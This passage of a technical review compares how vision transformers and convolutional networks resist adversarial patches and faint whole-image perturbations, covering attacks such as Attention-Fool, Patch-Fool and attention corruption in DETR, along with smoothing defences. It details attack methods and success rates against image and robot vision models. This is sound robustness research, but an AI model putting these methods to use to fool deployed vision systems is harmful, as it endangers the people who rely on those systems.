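PGD follows the gradient of the network's error, which combines both ways of changing the update. For small changes, the output of an attention head with weights *A* and values *V* changes by

$$\Delta(AV) \approx A\,\Delta V + (\Delta A)\,V$$

The first term is the effect of changing the values while the attention weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of changing the weights while the values stay fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the corresponding parts of the gradient and found that, in the early and middle layers, the part that flows through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that flows through the values.

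When a token's attention weight is near 0 or 1, the gradient shows little benefit from changing its score, mainly because the softmax curve is nearly flat there and a slight change in score barely changes the weight. If a patch's score starts at 0, it has to rise several points before the patch's weight begins to increase quickly.

PGD makes the imbalance worse because it keeps only the sign of the gradient. If brightening a pixel would raise the error by 1 through the values and lower it by 0.05 through the attention weights, PGD brightens the pixel. Darkening it might eventually have raised the error far more by moving the key towards the queries, but the gradient measures only the immediate effect.

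The imbalance is weaker near the output. In the last layer, the median ratio of the two parts is 0.44 for ViT-T, the smallest of the ViT models, 0.25 for ViT-B and 0.10 for DeiT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that models with larger ratios tend to be easier to fool. This fits the idea that ordinary attacks can exploit the attention weights without being designed to, when enough of the gradient passes through them.

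### What aiming at attention adds

Attention-Fool avoids the flat parts of the softmax curve by working with the attention scores before the softmax. It adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss that rewards a high score between the patch's key and the queries, either all of them or just the class token's. It combines the layers and heads with a smooth version of the maximum, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, so the attack can focus on the heads that are easiest to capture.

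Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD. They also tried PGD with momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps. The table shows the percentage of images that each model still classified correctly. Results with the attention term use the version that targets the class token.

| Model | No attack | PGD | PGD + attention term | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention term |
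|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel images | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel images | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

Adding the attention term to plain PGD cuts ViT-B's accuracy from 13.5% to 2.6%. The term makes little difference on DeiT-B, and ViT-T's accuracy was already 0.1% without it. Momentum alone lowers ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1%, almost as far as the attention term does. Much of plain PGD's weakness on ViT-B therefore came from poor optimisation rather than from ignoring attention in particular. The attention term helps most clearly on ViT-B with larger images, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the picture and adding the term to PGD with momentum cuts accuracy from 13.2% to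 1.9%.

Raising attention scores does not automatically cause errors. Lovisotto and colleagues rescale the queries and keys in every head to a common average size before computing the attention term. Without this step, ViT-B still classified about 80% of the attacked images correctly, probably because the attack concentrated on heads with naturally large scores, whether or not those heads matter for the answer. The choice of layer also matters. With momentum, applying the term to ViT-B's first layer alone reduced accuracy to 0.0%, but applying it to the second layer alone reduced accuracy only to 39.1%, compared with 3.1% when the attack used no attention term. In DeiT-B, applying the term to any one of the first three layers weakened the attack, despite the very large singular value in the first layer.

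The term also added little in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong class. On ViT-B, the success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6% with momentum and fell from 30.0% to 19.5% without it. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the two parts of the loss need different weights in this setting. Another reason may be the earlier distinction between suppression and promotion. Drawing attention to the patch deprives the class token of information about the real object, which can be enough to suppress the true class. Promoting a chosen class also requires the patch's value vector to carry the right content, which a high attention score does not ensure.

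### One token in an object detector

Lovisotto and colleagues found much stronger effects in DETR (detection transformer), which finds objects in a photograph and draws boxes around them. A convolutional backbone network first turns the image into a grid of features. Each position in the grid becomes a token, and a transformer encoder mixes these tokens before a decoder produces the boxes. The usual measure of success is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately.

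They put patches of three sizes in a corner of 100 photographs and tested four versions of DETR. The ordinary attack tried to make the detector classify everything as background. The attention-only attack ignored the detector's output and simply raised the scores of one key in the encoder's first layer. Detections that mostly overlapped the patch did not count, so a drop in precision means that the patch affected objects elsewhere in the picture. With the largest patch, which covers less than 0.64% of the image, these were the results:

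| Backbone | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 4.19 |

With a ResNet-101 backbone, attacking attention alone cut precision to about 2. With ResNet-50, it was only a little more effective than the ordinary attack, and sometimes no better when the patch was smaller. Across the four detectors and three patch sizes, it failed to beat the ordinary attack in 3 of 12 settings, all with ResNet-50.

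An experiment supports this explanation. A patch changes several of DETR's tokens, because each position in the backbone's grid draws on a large area of the image. Lovisotto and colleagues replaced only the targeted token with its counterpart from the clean image and left the other altered tokens in place. For the ResNet-101 detector, this raised precision under the attention-only attack from 2.05 to 50.71, close to the normal 54.41. Under the ordinary attack, it raised precision only from 31.76 to 33.35.

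Nearly all of the damage from the attention-only attack therefore passes through one token out of at least 625, while the ordinary attack does its damage through other tokens. The experiment does not fully separate the effects of attention and values, because the replaced token supplies both a key and a value. Restoring only the key and keeping the attacked value would separate them. However, the attack selected the patch only for its attention scores, so any harmful content in the value would be a by-product.

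### Choosing the patch by the attention it already receives

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) developed a similar attack, *Patch-Fool*, at about the same time. They also used attention to decide which part of the image to change. For each token in the clean image, they added up the attention weights it received from all tokens and heads in the fifth layer, then attacked the square whose token had the highest total.

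Attacking the most-attended square instead of a random one made little difference. On 2,500 ImageNet images, DeiT-B's accuracy was 22.12% when the most-attended square was attacked and 24.76% when a random one was. For the smaller DeiT-S, the figures were 6.25% and 7.41%. Presumably, a patch that can attract attention wherever it is doesn't need a location that already receives it. Lovisotto and colleagues similarly found that moving their patch from the corner to the centre changed the transformers' accuracy only slightly.

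Fu and colleagues also rewarded the patch for attracting attention, but they used the attention weights after the softmax. Adding this reward to the cross-entropy loss made the attack much weaker, and DeiT-B's accuracy rose from 22.12% to 63.46%. Evidently, a change that attracts more attention can make an error less likely. They solved this by removing, at each step, any part of the attention gradient that opposed the cross-entropy gradient. Accuracy then fell to 18.95%, about three points lower than without any attention reward.

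Lovisotto and colleagues compared the Attention-Fool loss with Fu and colleagues' loss, using the same optimiser and a fixed patch location for both. Attention-Fool left ViT-B with an accuracy of 0.1%, compared with 17.5% for Fu and colleagues' loss. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the difference to the flat parts of the softmax curve.

### Errors without captured attention

Results so far show that capturing attention is enough to make some models fail but isn't necessary, because whole-image perturbations cause errors while changing attention much less. Fu and colleagues drew attention maps of DeiT-S for one image before and after a 20-step PGD attack that changed pixel values by at most 0.003, less than one brightness step. The maps hardly differed at any depth, yet the same kind of attack reduced the model's accuracy from 79.53% to 11.40%.

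*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) combines the attention weights of all layers of DeiT-S into one map per image and compares the maps before and after three faint whole-image attacks. The average correlations over many images were between 0.87 and 0.92. Such maps can miss a change in one important head, so attention may still have contributed to the errors.

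An attack can also succeed without using the gradient through the attention weights. In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) treated these weights as constants when computing each step on ViT-B, which removes the second term of the product rule. This raised the fooling rate on other models from 29.92% to 42.47%. The rate fell as they let the gradient pass through the attention weights in more layers.

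Wei and colleagues suggest that attention patterns are specific to each model, so a perturbation that exploits them works less well on other models. The attention weights still changed when the models processed the finished images, although the attack was not designed to change them. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can find effective perturbations by considering only the values, but it does not show that the resulting errors are independent of changes in attention. Running the attacked images with the attention weights from the clean images would test whether the errors depend on those changes.

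### Captured attention without errors

Some patches of ordinary photographs already attract an unusually large share of the class token's attention, and the network still classifies the photographs correctly. These patches usually lie in plain areas such as a uniform background, and their tokens have very large values. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, 2025) traced them in one model to fewer than ten neurons that are highly active at those positions. They could make any chosen patch attract the attention instead by copying these neurons' highest activation to that patch's position and setting the neurons to zero everywhere else.

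These tokens seem harmless because they pass on a summary of the whole image, whereas an adversarial patch that captures attention replaces information about the image with its own content. The tokens lose most of the information about their own part of the image, but a linear classifier that used only one such token from DINOv2, a large vision transformer, identified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Accuracy was 73.3% with a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% with the class token.

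Jiang and colleagues used the effect as a defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object and the network classifies the word instead of the object. Moving the large activations onto the writing drew more attention to that region, but it made the network 43% more robust because the affected tokens no longer carried the text.

Many papers treat captured attention as the general explanation of how patches work. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), which proposes a defence, says that a patch increases attention to its own token, which steers the class token towards a wrong answer. Attention maps often show this shift, but it can be partial. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) found that some of DeiT's attention moved to the patch while most stayed on the object.

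*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) made similar maps for robots that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements, averaging the attention from the instruction's words to each part of the image. An adversarial patch drew attention away from the objects in both the first and last layers, and also away from the robot arm in the first layer. The comparison included patches of random noise, so the shift did not come just from covering part of the scene. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made this shift one of the goals of its attack. The patch also had to change the image features and how well they matched the instruction, so the attack's success does not show how much the shift in attention contributed.

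### Flattening attention works too

A patch concentrates attention in one place, but spreading attention evenly can be just as damaging. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) optimises a faint perturbation of the whole image to change only the attention scores in DETR's encoder, ignoring the detector's output. The perturbation stays within the usual limit of 8/255 and takes ten PGD steps.

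Jayasundara and colleagues tested an attack with four different goals for the attention scores of tokens that lie on detected objects. On the 5,000 images of the standard test set, DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone had a precision of 42.1 without the attack. Precision fell to 0.97 when the attack aimed to make all the scores equal, to 1.28 when it aimed to reverse their order, to 2.58 when it aimed to shuffle them, and to 2.48 when it aimed to move the highest score to the key that had received the least attention and flatten the rest. Random noise of the same size reduced precision only to 39.9, and the best earlier attack, which targeted the detector's output, reduced it to 4.1.

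Attacking the scores again worked better than attacking the weights. When the goal was equal attention, the attack left a precision of 0.97 when it targeted the scores and 7.96 when it targeted the weights after the softmax. This supports the explanation based on the flat parts of the curve. Of the six encoder layers, attacking the last, which feeds directly into the decoder, gave the lowest precision, and attacking the third gave the highest, 7.36.

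Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure rather than in any particular way of disturbing it. The four goals support the claim that attention need not gather on one harmful token. But the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, so it changes the tokens' values as well as their attention scores. An attack could make all the scores equal by erasing the differences between tokens, which would also destroy the content the detector needs. Random noise is a weak control because it hardly changes the tokens. A better control would change the tokens as much as the attack does while keeping the scores unchanged.

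### Do other kinds of attention avoid the problem?

Some newer detectors use deformable attention, in which each query reads from only a few positions, often four. The network predicts these positions and their weights from the query, without comparing it with every key. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* that patches designed for ordinary attention do not work on these models. Many queries never read from a given key, no matter how closely it matches them.

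The query-key geometry is therefore specific to dot-product attention, but deformable attention has its own weakness. Alam and colleagues used one patch to redirect the queries' sampling positions towards a second patch, which contained the pattern that fools the detector, and precision fell to 0%. Jayasundara and colleagues' method also works on deformable attention, since it only requires a set of weights to disturb. Reversing the order of the scores reduced the precision of DINO, a detector that uses deformable attention, from 56.8 to 1.44.

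Differential attention changes the weights in another way. It computes two sets of attention weights, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and uses *A*<sub>1</sub> − λ*A*<sub>2</sub>, so that attention to irrelevant tokens cancels out. One might expect it to cancel some of a patch's effect as well. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that the subtraction can also amplify a perturbation. If *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two sets' gradients and θ is the angle between them, the size *g* of the combined gradient satisfies

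$$g^2 = g_1^2 + \lambda^2 g_2^2 - 2\lambda\, g_1 g_2 \cos\theta$$

When λ is 0.8, its usual starting value, two gradients of size 1 combine into a gradient of size 0.2 if they point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. In the second case, a small change in the image has nearly twice the effect it would have on either set alone. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training encourages opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens attention only when one set rises where the other falls.

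In one set of tests, patches and whole-image attacks generally fooled models with differential attention at least as often as models with standard attention. The gap was larger on CIFAR and COCO images than on ImageNet. Adding more differential attention layers made the models more resistant to small perturbations, but the benefit faded as the perturbations grew.

Training can greatly affect how often a patch fools a vision transformer, even when the attention mechanism stays the same. Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested realistic patches on four vision transformers that they had fine-tuned to tell whether an image contains a person. The patches fooled one model 40.04% of the time and another 99.97%, although both use standard attention and cut the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares.

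## Are transformers fooled in a different way from convolutional networks?

A vision transformer is easier to fool than a convolutional network of similar size when the attacker replaces one small square of the image that lines up with a token. When the attacker makes faint changes to the whole image, which network is easier to fool depends largely on how researchers trained the two. Researchers usually train transformers for longer, with stronger distortions of the training images and a different optimiser, so comparing a public ViT with a public ResNet tests the training as well as the architecture.

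### Two pairs trained alike

Gu, Tresp and Qin removed most of this difference in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by training ResNet50 with the recipe for DeiT-small, and ResNet18 with the recipe for DeiT-tiny. The first pair is well matched. DeiT-small has 22 million parameters and classifies 79.85% of ImageNet test images correctly, while ResNet50 has 25 million and reaches 78.79%. The second pair is less well matched, since ResNet18 has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-tiny but is about three percentage points less accurate.

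They attacked only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly. The attacker could replace between one and four squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each covering exactly one DeiT token, and had 10,000 gradient steps to lower the true class's probability. In a separate test, Gu and colleagues damaged randomly chosen squares with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity. The table gives the fooling rates in percent:

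| Network | 1 adversarial patch | 2 | 4 | 32 corrupted squares | 96 | 160 | All 196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| DeiT-small | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 |
| ResNet18 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 |

One adversarial patch fools DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50, but with 160 corrupted squares, ResNet50 makes about twice as many errors as DeiT-small. DeiT-small is also more vulnerable to targeted attacks, where one patch succeeds on 24.9% of images, compared with 7.4% for ResNet50. Successful attacks on DeiT-small also need fewer steps on average (294, compared with 455 for ResNet50).

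Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A ResNet's filters apply the same weights everywhere, so the network processes a damaged square like any other. A transformer computes its attention weights from the image, so it can give a noisy square less weight and rely on the others. An attacker can exploit this by designing a square whose key closely matches the queries, so that the square gets more weight than it should.

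Their figures for ordinary corruption fit this account, though they do not point this out. When 160 of the 196 squares are corrupted, the transformer can still attend to 36 intact ones, and DeiT-small's fooling rate is 21.3 points lower than ResNet50's. When all 196 are corrupted, that advantage drops to 10.9 points. For DeiT-tiny it drops from 20.6 to 5.4. Since no intact squares are left, the remaining advantage must have some other cause.

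The direct evidence that DeiT ignores corrupted squares is weaker, because it consists of pictures. For DeiT, Gu and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map. Rollout does not work on a ResNet, so they averaged its feature maps. In the pictures, DeiT gives little weight to corrupted squares on the object, while the ResNet's maps hardly change. However, some of the difference between the two models' maps may come from the different methods used to make them.

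### How far does attention shift?

Gu and colleagues compared transformers and convolutional networks under adversarial patches using a measure that works for both. They computed how much a small change in each pixel would change a class's score, took the absolute values, and added them up separately over the patch and over the whole image. This measures sensitivity, not attention, but it shows how much the network's output depends on the patch when the image changes slightly.

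For the true class, a single patch covering 0.51% of the image accounted for 1.98% of the total in DeiT-small and 0.42% in ResNet50. The patch's share of the total was therefore about four times its share of the image area in DeiT-small and slightly below it in ResNet50. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which covers 2.04% of the image, accounted for 5.33% in DeiT-small and 1.40% in ResNet50.

The networks clearly differ, but about 98% of DeiT-small's sensitivity still lies outside the smaller patch. The most sensitive pixel in the image fell inside that patch in only 8.3% of cases, though this is 16 times the rate expected by chance. Gu and colleagues' later mathematical argument nevertheless assumes that the patch's attention weight is close to 1 and all others are close to 0.

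The gradient may understate the patch's influence. The attacker has already adjusted these pixels over thousands of steps, so further small changes may make little difference even if the patch determines the prediction. Recording the class token's attention weights in every head would be a more direct test for DeiT, although a ResNet has no equivalent.

### Networks with less attention, or none

If attention causes the weakness to patches, networks that use it differently or not at all should be harder to fool. Gu and colleagues trained several other architectures and attacked them with a single patch. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into squares as DeiT does, but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Its fooling rate was 31.36%, about the same as ResNet50's and about half of DeiT-small's, so cutting the image into squares is not enough to explain DeiT's vulnerability.

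Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that one patch cannot dominate the whole image because only nearby tokens can attend to it within a layer. LeViT, which uses convolutional layers followed by attention, fell between the convolutional networks and the ordinary transformers in robustness.

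The attention account predicts this order, but the networks also differ in other ways. DeiT classifies from a single class token, so a patch that captures that token's attention can change the answer. Mixer, Swin and LeViT average all their final tokens, so a patch has to affect many of them. Swin also starts with tokens of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 16-by-16 patch covers 16 of them instead of one. LeViT's first convolutions mix neighbouring pixels before any attention is applied. Testing a DeiT trained to average its tokens would show how much the class token matters, and testing a Swin with unrestricted attention would show how much its attention windows matter.

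Swin's low fooling rate shows only that it resists the attack Gu and colleagues used, which follows the gradient of the network's error. Lovisotto and colleagues found that such attacks miss much of what a patch can do through attention, so an attack designed for shifting windows might fool Swin more often.

### Smoothing the attention weights

Gu and colleagues also intervened on attention directly. They divided every attention score by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax:

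$$\alpha_{ij}^{(T)} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Z_{ik}/T}}$$

Here *Z*<sub>ij</sub> is the score between token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* above 1 brings them closer together, so the weights become more even. In a softmax over 197 tokens where the patch scores 8 and the other tokens score 0, the patch's weight is 94% at the normal temperature of 1. At *T* = 2 its score becomes 4 and its weight falls to 22%, and at *T* = 4 its weight falls to under 4%.

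In their tests, smoothing made DeiT and LeViT harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely reduced accuracy on clean images, but it had little effect on Swin. These tests are better evidence for the role of attention than the maps are, because the researchers changed attention and the fooling rate changed with it.

They support the method with an inequality. It says that smoothing brings a token's update closer to what it would have been on the clean image. With the distances written out, the claim is

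$$\Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(T)}x_j-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^{*}x_j\Big\rVert \;<\; \Big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j-\sum_j\alpha_{ij}^{*}x_j\Big\rVert$$

where α is the attention weight under attack, α* the weight on the clean image and *x*<sub>j</sub> the content of token *j*. Gu and colleagues state this without proving it, and it can't hold in general. Suppose that nobody has attacked the image and that the token on a dog's head scores 8 while the others score 0. The right-hand side is then zero, because the ordinary weights equal the clean ones. Smoothing cuts the head's weight from 94% to 22%, so the left-hand side is larger. The inequality is plausible only when the patch has captured most of the attention and the clean weights were fairly even. It also uses the same *x*<sub>j</sub> on both sides of each subtraction, which leaves out any change in the content of the patch's own token.

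An attacker who knows the temperature can also try to compensate by raising the patch's score. At *T* = 2, a patch with a score of 16 regains its 94% of the attention. Whether it can reach that score depends on the geometry of the queries and keys, which smoothing doesn't change.

### Alignment, position and training

The 61.5% fooling rate depends on the patch lining up with DeiT's grid. When Gu and colleagues placed a patch of the same size at random, so that it usually covered parts of several tokens, the rate fell to 47.9%. That is still higher than ResNet50's rate, but the gap shrank by nearly half.

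Moving a finished patch without optimising it again shows the effect of the grid more clearly. The patch fooled DeiT-small on 0.27% of images when shifted sideways by one pixel, and on 8.43% when shifted by 16 pixels, exactly onto the next token. The corresponding rates for ResNet50 were 0.06% and 0.31%. Gu and colleagues say that patches remain highly effective after a shift that aligns them with a token, which fits DeiT-tiny (29.15%) better than DeiT-small, where the patch loses most of its effect.

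A patch fools DeiT about equally often wherever it is, but it fools a ResNet more often near the centre of the image. This is true even for photographs whose main object is in a corner, so the cause is not just that ImageNet objects tend to be central. Gu and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect more neurons in a ResNet. Choosing the patch's position would therefore help an attacker more against ResNet50 than against DeiT-small, so an average over positions overstates the gap between the two models for an attacker who can choose.

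Training choices can also change a ResNet's fooling rate by tens of points. On CIFAR-10, one patch fooled a ResNet18 on 51.3% of images when the network used weight standardisation, which rescales each filter's weights. The rate was 71.1% when it also used group normalisation, which rescales activations within groups of channels. Both versions had about the same accuracy on clean images. The 20-point difference is about two-thirds of the one between DeiT-small and ResNet50 on ImageNet.

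The ranking changes under a different kind of patch attack, which takes its patterns from a ready-made dictionary of textures. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used this attack on DeiT-S and ResNet-50, with up to four patches that together covered at most 10% of the image. (This is a different group from the Bai and colleagues who suppressed channels in ResNets.) DeiT-S still classified 47.7% of images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

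Most of that gap came from training. DeiT's recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, so the network learns from images that contain foreign patches. When Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, its accuracy under attack rose to 49.1%, and adding random distortions raised it to 52.4%. With all three of DeiT's augmentations, the ResNet reached 48.6%, almost the same as DeiT-S.

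With similar augmentations, the two architectures are about equally robust to texture patches, but DeiT is much weaker against the patches of Gu and colleagues. The attention account could explain this difference. Texture patches come from a dictionary and need not line up with the token grid, so the attacker has little control over any particular token's key, whereas Gu and colleagues' attacker adjusts every pixel of exactly one token.

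### Faint changes to the whole image

The difference between DeiT and the ResNets disappears when the attacker can change the whole image. Gu and colleagues also ran their attack with changes of at most 8/255. In a single 16-by-16 square, it fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet50 on 2.9%. In a 32-by-32 square, the rates were 38.7% and 20.9%, and over the whole image both were 100%. A comparison cannot show which network is weaker if every network fails on every image, and this problem explains much of the disagreement in the early studies of whole-image attacks.

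Four groups published comparisons of the adversarial robustness of transformers and convolutional networks in 2021. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk found that transformers had no advantage. Bai and colleagues also found no advantage once they used a suitable training recipe for the convolutional network. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues found that which type of network was more robust depended on the training data and the attack.

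The first three groups used very different perturbation limits on ImageNet. The table gives each limit in brightness steps and the accuracy that remained under attack. The attack was AutoAttack, except for Mahmood and colleagues, whose results are for one part of AutoAttack, an automatically tuned version of PGD.

| Study | Limit (brightness steps) | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
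| Shao and colleagues | 0.26 | ViT-B/16: 39.8% | ResNet50: 13.2% |
| | 2.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.26 | DeiT-S: 22.1% | ResNet-50: 17.8% |
| | 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | 15.8 | ViT-B/16: 0.0% | ResNet-50: 0.0% |

None of these networks had adversarial training. They differ only when the attacker can change each pixel value by at most a fraction of a brightness step, and at larger limits they all fail completely. The results of Shao and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Mahmood and colleagues.

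At the smallest perturbation limit, Shao and colleagues found a gap of 26.6 points, while Bai and colleagues found one of 4.3. Bai and colleagues compared networks of similar size and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet without extra data. Shao and colleagues used public networks. Their ViT-B/16 had 87 million parameters and had trained on 14 million additional images, while their ResNet50 had 25 million parameters and no additional images. Shao and colleagues argue that each architecture should be judged at its best, since a common recipe may suit one better than the other. That is a reasonable way to choose a network for use, but it can't isolate the effect of architecture. In their tests, a version of DeiT-S that had learned partly by imitating another network kept 43.1% accuracy under the same attack that left Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S with 22.1%. The two architectures are nearly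 the same, so training can evidently shift the result by about 20 points.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared transformers and ResNets trained on about 1.3 million, 13 million or 300 million images, using attacks limited to changes of one brightness step. With the smallest dataset, transformers were more robust than ResNets of the same size, especially to PGD. With the medium dataset, ResNets were more robust to a single gradient step, while transformers were more robust to PGD. With the largest dataset, robustness to a single gradient step depended mainly on the size of the network.

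### Fine patterns and early layers

Shao and colleagues tested whether their transformers' advantage came from the kinds of patterns each network uses. They computed a PGD perturbation for each network, split it into coarse and fine patterns with a filter, and added each part to the image separately. At a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, the fine part alone reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 3.3% and ViT-B/16's to 33.4%. The coarse part alone left both between 55% and 60%. They conclude that transformers learn fewer of the fine patterns, such as edges and thin lines, that predict the class in the training data but mean little to people.

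The comparison between networks is informative because both received the same filter. Comparing fine and coarse patterns is less informative because the coarse perturbation is probably much weaker to begin with. The coarse filter keeps about 2% of an image's frequency components, while the fine filter keeps about 73%. A later review, *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), reports that transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets under small changes to phase, which determines where the waves that make up an image have their peaks.

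Other networks in Shao and colleagues' tests suggest that attention alone does not explain the difference in robustness. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, kept 34.5% accuracy at the smallest perturbation limit, close to ViT-B/16's 39.8%. Swin, which has attention in every block, kept only 7.9%, less than the ResNet50. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network built with many design choices from transformers, kept 15.9%. The networks also differ in size and training.

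The first layers may matter more. One of the transformers receives its tokens from a ResNet instead of directly from the pixels. It has the same 12 attention layers as ViT-B/16 and is more accurate on clean images (84.0% against 75.7%), but its accuracy under attack is only 27.7%. Shao and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to fine patterns that the convolutional part picks up. Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments also pointed to the early layers, but in convolutional networks.

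Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Under 40 steps of PGD, Swin kept 40.0% accuracy and ConvNeXt kept 42.4%, both far higher than under AutoAttack. ViT-S/16's accuracy fell less, from 55.4% under PGD to 48.1% under AutoAttack. A comparison using only PGD would have ranked Swin well above every ResNet.

### Comparisons after adversarial training

Networks trained in the ordinary way all fail at the usual perturbation limits, so comparing how much each architecture benefits from adversarial training is more useful. In Bai and colleagues' first comparison, the transformer DeiT-S kept 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while ResNet-50 kept 26.41%. They then replaced the ResNet's ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, a smooth function that DeiT already uses, and the ResNet's accuracy rose to 35.51%.

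Changing the activation function therefore closed a nine-point gap without adding attention. A smooth function probably helps because adversarial training relies on gradients, and the gradient of a ReLU jumps at zero. The two recipes still differed in other ways. DeiT-S needed its own optimiser and a gradual increase in image distortions, without which its accuracy under a short PGD attack was about 4% instead of 44%. When Bai and colleagues trained it with the ResNet recipe, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%. They compared each architecture under a recipe that suits it, whereas Gu and colleagues used one recipe for both.

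Later comparisons disagree about whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust. *RobustART* (2021) used aligned training settings and found that transformers and MLP-Mixers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks but handle ordinary corruption worse. The second finding conflicts with Gu and colleagues' results on corrupted squares. Data augmentation may explain some of the conflict, since *RobustART* also found that augmentation usually improves resistance to ordinary corruption and can reduce resistance to attacks.

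Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attributed the earlier contradictions to different limits on perturbation size. They tested 55 ImageNet models and plotted accuracy over a range of limits. In their tests, adversarial training worked much better on transformers than on convolutional networks, and Swin did best, with more than 60% accuracy at a limit of 4/255. They credit its combination of attention with a hierarchy of scales. *EasyRobust* (2025) also reports an advantage for the transformer among small models, with ViT-S/16 scoring 4.30 points higher than ResNet50 under AutoAttack. If that ResNet50 used ReLU, as the standard version does, the activation function could account for the difference.

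The gap is smaller between modern networks of equal size. Reznik and colleagues list AutoAttack results for the four adversarially trained networks that they compared with human judgements:

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
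| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ViT-B/16 scores 7.5 percentage points higher than ResNet-101, but it is twice as large and was trained on a longer schedule with stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which are almost the same size and had similar training schedules, differ by 2.2 percentage points, or 22 of the 1,000 test images. ConvNeXt-L scores far higher than ResNet-101, the older convolutional network, and Swin-L scores far higher than ViT-B/16, the older transformer.

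In the largest comparison of this kind, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a convolutional network did best on all six small datasets tested. The paper used adversarial training to adapt 40 pretrained networks, with between 5 and 90 million parameters, to each dataset. It tuned the settings separately for each combination of network, dataset and training method. A ConvNeXt did best overall, followed by two networks that mix convolution and attention.

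These rankings combine accuracy on clean images, under ordinary corruption and under three kinds of adversarial attack, so they don't measure adversarial robustness alone. The convolutional and mixed networks also gained from the TRADES version of adversarial training, while the networks based on attention did about equally well with either version. Part of the advantage may therefore come from how well the training method suits the architecture. Attention may also do better at larger scales, according to the study, and Wang and colleagues set their ImageNet record with a billion-parameter transformer.

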